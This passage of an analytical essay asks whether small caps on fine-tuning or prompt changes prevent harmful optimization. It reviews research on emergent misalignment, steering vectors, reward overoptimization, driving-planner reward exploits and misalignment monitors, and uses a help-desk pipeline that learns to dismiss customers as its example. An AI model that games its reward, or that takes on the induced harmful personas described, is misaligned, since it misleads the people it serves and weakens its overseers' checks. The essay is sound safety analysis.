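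Many models do not reliably show emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but in only two of twelve open models across repeated runs, and larger models were more prone to it. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. When they trained on medical data, stopping early avoided the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases. A developer might therefore prevent more of this harm by limiting training length than by limiting adapter size.

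### Higher and lower ranks

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that misalignment fell as rank rose, the opposite of what we would expect if small updates kept behaviour within bounds. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code and collected 800 answers to unrelated questions at each rank.

| Trained part | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of coherent prose answers |
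|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| All weights | 0.3% | at most 1.6% |

Higher-rank models often answered in code, which could have hidden their misalignment. The second column of percentages leaves out code answers, and the decline remains.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a general tendency to act harmfully that the model already has. This would also make insecure code more likely, and so lower the training loss more easily than building a new mechanism. To test this, they compared the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) for different answers and found a direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. Low-rank training moved the model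 along this direction, and full fine-tuning moved it slightly the other way.

If this explanation is right, a tight cap on an update can make its effects broader, because the smallest update that improves performance on a narrow task may be one that changes the model's general character. At the help desk, the smallest update that gets more tickets marked as resolved might make the model pushier in every conversation.

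The pattern does not hold everywhere. On the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the same model, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. The adapters also learned little of the narrow task, with insecure code rates of 1.4% at rank 1 and 5.4% at rank 64, so longer training might give different results. Extra capacity gave no protection when the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on bad medical advice instead of insecure code, as full fine-tuning produced about 22% misaligned answers.

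Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found much less difference between the methods on models with 7 to 9 billion weights. LoRA moved the models' activations in nearly the same main direction from rank 4 to rank 128. On harmful data, full fine-tuning moved them in nearly the same direction as LoRA, while Drake and Eberstadt found opposite directions. The two studies used different models and mostly different data, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

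The data may matter more than the rank of the update. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the untuned model's activations to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the harmful training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as medical advice as computer code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. For the help desk, this suggests that bad behaviour learned from tickets would appear most in conversations that resemble tickets.

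All these adapters are large compared with a tight cap. Even a rank-1 adapter on every large matrix of Qwen2.5-32B trains about 8 million parameters. The experiments show that low rank is not a safeguard, but they do not show what an update of a few hundred bits would do.

### Demonstrations and steering vectors

Changes to the prompt can have the same effect without training. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025), Nikita Afonin and others put narrow examples of harmful answers into the prompts of three leading models and then asked unrelated questions. With 64 examples, between 2% and 17% of the answers were misaligned, and with 256, up to 58% were.

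If the examples already exist in a pool of 6,000, choosing 64 of them in order takes about 800 bits, and choosing 256 takes about 3,200. A cap of 1,000 bits would allow 64 examples but not 256, so a cap might at least limit how strong the effect gets.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that such examples spread misalignment when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue, but not in the same way when it presented them as evidence to consult. Some models were much more susceptible than others. This is a concern for pipelines because prompt optimizers such as DSPy present demonstrations as behaviour to continue. If the help desk's highest-scoring runs are those in which the model brushed customers off, the optimizer will copy them into the prompt as examples of good work.

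Experiments on activations suggest why a small update can be enough to misalign a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the untuned model that are shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. When these directions were added to the activations of a model that had never been fine-tuned, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. If someone already has the model, the procedure for finding the directions and the data that procedure uses, they only need to be told how strongly to add the directions, which takes a few bits.

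*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also produced the effect with steering vectors, without changing the weights. A moderate strength caused the most misalignment, because a very strong vector made the text meaningless. On Qwen3.5-27B, adding the vector at certain later layers had almost no effect. The researchers were looking for misalignment. An optimizer that only tries to raise a score might never find the same vectors, but a cap would not stop it from using them if they raised the score.

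### Older evidence that capacity matters

The best-known evidence for the other side comes from agents trained from scratch. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents in four simulated environments with rewards that only approximated the real goal. More capable agents often earned a higher measured reward while doing worse at the real goal. Capability included network size, training time and how finely the agent could control its actions.

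In one environment, the agent controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a motorway. The real goal was short journeys, but the reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, which held up the cars behind but let motorway traffic move fast. In some cases, the real outcome worsened suddenly once capability passed a threshold.

A limit on network size would have prevented this exploit because the small networks could not find or carry out the strategy. A cap on tuning is not equivalent, because a pretrained language model already has most of the abilities it needs to mislead a customer and the cap does not remove them.

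In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied language models. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for the true goal and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimized against the smaller ones and watched what happened to the true score. To measure how far optimization had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence

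D = average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)] over answers y from the tuned model

Here π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the untuned model gives it. With d = √D, the change in the true score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The true score rises at first, reaches its maximum at d = e^(α/β − 1), and then falls while the measured score keeps rising. Larger reward models delayed the fall. The size of the model that was being optimized mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it did not exploit the reward noticeably more.

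They found a similar rise and fall when they left the weights unchanged, sampled n answers to each prompt, and kept the one with the highest measured score. This gives D = log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. A cap on tuned parameters would not affect this selection, but a cap on the number of samples would.

### Divergence and rank

If the harm depends on how far the model moves from its starting point, limiting that movement could help. Rottman and colleagues tested whether low-rank adapters do this. They trained three models with 1 to 3 billion weights by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, using adapters from rank 4 to 128. Divergence from the original model rose steadily with rank. Models with adapters of rank 64 and above diverged roughly ten times as much as those with rank 16 and below.

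They also derived a bound for a much simpler case, a one-layer classifier:

D ≤ μe^μ, where μ = √(rk) (‖B₀‖ ‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖ ‖ΔB‖)

Here r is the rank, k is the width of the input, A₀ and B₀ are the adapter's starting matrices, ΔA and ΔB are the changes to them during training, and ‖·‖ measures a matrix's size. The bound rises with √r, but because it is only an upper limit, it does not prove that the actual divergence rises. Rottman and colleagues present it as an intuition for real language models rather than a prediction.

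One study compared a rank-16 adapter with full fine-tuning on Gemma-3-1B, with and without the explicit penalty for divergence that training often includes. In both cases, the adapter diverged about a tenth as much as full fine-tuning. Removing the penalty left full fine-tuning with a reward of zero but barely changed the adapter's reward. This supports using low rank to stabilize training, as does the rank collapse that *Structure Over Scale* reports at high ranks.

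But the adapters may have stayed close to the original model mainly because they learned little. After training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved between 75.6% and 77.6% of the GSM8K problems at every rank. Morris and colleagues list 76.0% for the same model without tuning. This comparison suggests little or no gain, though differences in set-up could hide a real one. All the runs used one random seed, one learning rate and 300 steps. A reward for correct answers also gives a model few flaws to exploit.

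Divergence is also an average, so capping it does not rule out rare but serious harm. Suppose an update makes the help desk give a dangerous reply to one ticket in 1,000, and the original model had a one-in-a-million chance of giving that reply. The update adds about 20 bits of divergence on that ticket and none on the rest, for an average of 0.02 bits. Capping the length of a change does not cap divergence either, because an instruction to answer in French takes only a few tokens but causes an enormous divergence.

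### A driving planner and a reasoning reward

*To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) shows exploitation in self-driving software with both a large and a very small number of trained parameters. The researchers adapted a program that plans a car's path for the next eight seconds. They measured each path's lateral offset, the greatest sideways distance from the line of the starting lane. The training reward instead combined progress, following the route, comfort and safety.

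One test used a rank-128 adapter with 2.5 million parameters, trained to maximize the reward on the test maps themselves. The table compares it with the existing planner and with a rank-4 adapter that learned to imitate a mixture of existing planners. Offsets are in metres.

| Planner | Knowledge Hub | Ishiodai | Morikoro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing planner | 4.5 | 4.8 | 31.9 |
| Rank 4, trained by imitation | 6.1 | 4.1 | 18.9 |
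| Rank 128, trained on reward | 24.1 | 24.3 | 24.4 |

The large adapter's offsets were almost identical on three very different maps, so it had probably settled on much the same path on all of them. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues explain that the reward has maxima at large offsets and that a high-capacity adapter reaches these first.

The comparison doesn't isolate capacity, because the small adapter never trained on the reward and trained for 300 steps, against 2,000 for the large one. In another experiment in the same study, 500 steps of reward training on a mixture of old and new scenes reduced the average offset from 12.4 to 6.9 metres. So the reward doesn't always lead to bad paths, and the length of training or the choice of scenes could explain the failure just as well as the rank.

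In the same study, a method called TENT led to an exploit despite tuning only the scale and shift settings of certain layers, about 0.01% of the model's parameters. Its objective was to make several sampled plans for the same scene agree. The average offset fell to 3.4 metres, which would normally be an excellent result, but the planner had begun to produce similar paths regardless of the road. The average distance between plans for different scenes fell from over 100 metres to about 10. A related method that adjusted the same kind of settings according to location produced plans that moved the car only 12 metres in eight seconds, compared with 164 for the existing planner.

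Gernitis's student report supports the same conclusion, but is weaker evidence. In the runs that rewarded each reasoning step, accuracy collapsed as the answers filled up with steps, both at rank 1 and with full fine-tuning. But the reward was unusually easy to exploit, because every new line counted as a step and the scoring model rated steps only on plausibility, without access to the correct answer. The updates had also become about nine times too large before the answers grew long, so unstable training explains part of the collapse.

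### Reading the change

A defender of caps could reply that short changes to text have the added advantage of being readable. Anyone reviewing the help desk's prompt would question a sentence that asks customers to mark tickets resolved before they get help. The 13 numbers of a TinyLoRA adapter could have the same effect, but a reviewer would learn nothing by looking at them. On this view, a cap is useful because it pushes developers towards changes that people can check.

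Reviewing prompts by reading them works best when they are a few sentences long. GEPA's prompt for the privacy benchmark PUPA was several pages long, and a pipeline may have a dozen such prompts. A reviewer may also read a whole prompt without seeing how it will affect the model. For example, the harmful prompt that Agrawal and colleagues found contained trivia about honey and dolphins. The trivia would look odd to a reviewer, but nothing in it explains why the model would stop giving numbers as answers.

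An exploit can also look like good advice. The instruction "End every reply with a clear statement that the problem is solved" could pass as a style rule, but it might raise the help desk's score by persuading customers to give up. To test the defender's reply directly, researchers could give reviewers prompts optimized for deliberately flawed scores and measure how often the reviewers identify the flaw.

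Reading the training data may not be enough either. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that were all appropriate in their own setting, then tested the models in settings where the same behaviour was wrong. Misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% after, and those about privacy from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The experiment used fine-tuning, but demonstrations in a prompt could plausibly mislead a model in the same way, and a reviewer who approved each demonstration separately would not notice the problem.

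Weight changes can be inspected to some extent. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that tracks a model's activations along seven directions, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and predicts how often the model will give misaligned answers. They tested it on 468 versions of models saved during training, using datasets new to the monitor. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the safe ones. They warn that it may need recalibration for a new model or training method. The monitor is also designed to detect general misalignment, so it could miss a help-desk model that is polite and honest in most conversations but discourages follow-up questions.

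Removing a bad tendency from inside the model is less reliable. In the persona-subspace experiments, keeping the harmful directions out of the activations prevented misalignment completely. But when Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from its misalignment direction while training all its weights on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

### The model, its tools and its permissions

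How much harm a composite can do depends heavily on things that tuning doesn't change, including the base model. Training the same rank-1 adapter on the same insecure code led a 32-billion-parameter model to give misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with no more than about 2% for smaller models in the same family. Larger models also need fewer trained parameters to reach a given share of the gain. A cap of 1,000 bits therefore probably allows larger changes in behaviour each time the developer moves to a stronger model.

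Tools and permissions matter at least as much. If the help desk can only send text, the ten-word sentence wastes customers' time and corrupts the records. If the pipeline can also issue refunds, close accounts and read payment details, an equally short instruction could make it close the accounts of customers who complain often. The two changes take about the same number of bits, and the difference in harm comes entirely from what the software lets the pipeline do.

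Limits on permissions also give an assurance that a cap on tuning does not. If the refund tool refuses any payment above $50 and accepts at most 100 payments a day, the pipeline cannot pay out more than $5,000 a day, whatever the optimizer has done to its prompts or weights. Drexler's external constraints on AI services include such limits. These limits would not stop the help desk from discouraging customers, because it cannot work without permission to send replies. To reduce that harm, the developer would have to change the score, for example by asking a sample of customers a month later whether their software works.
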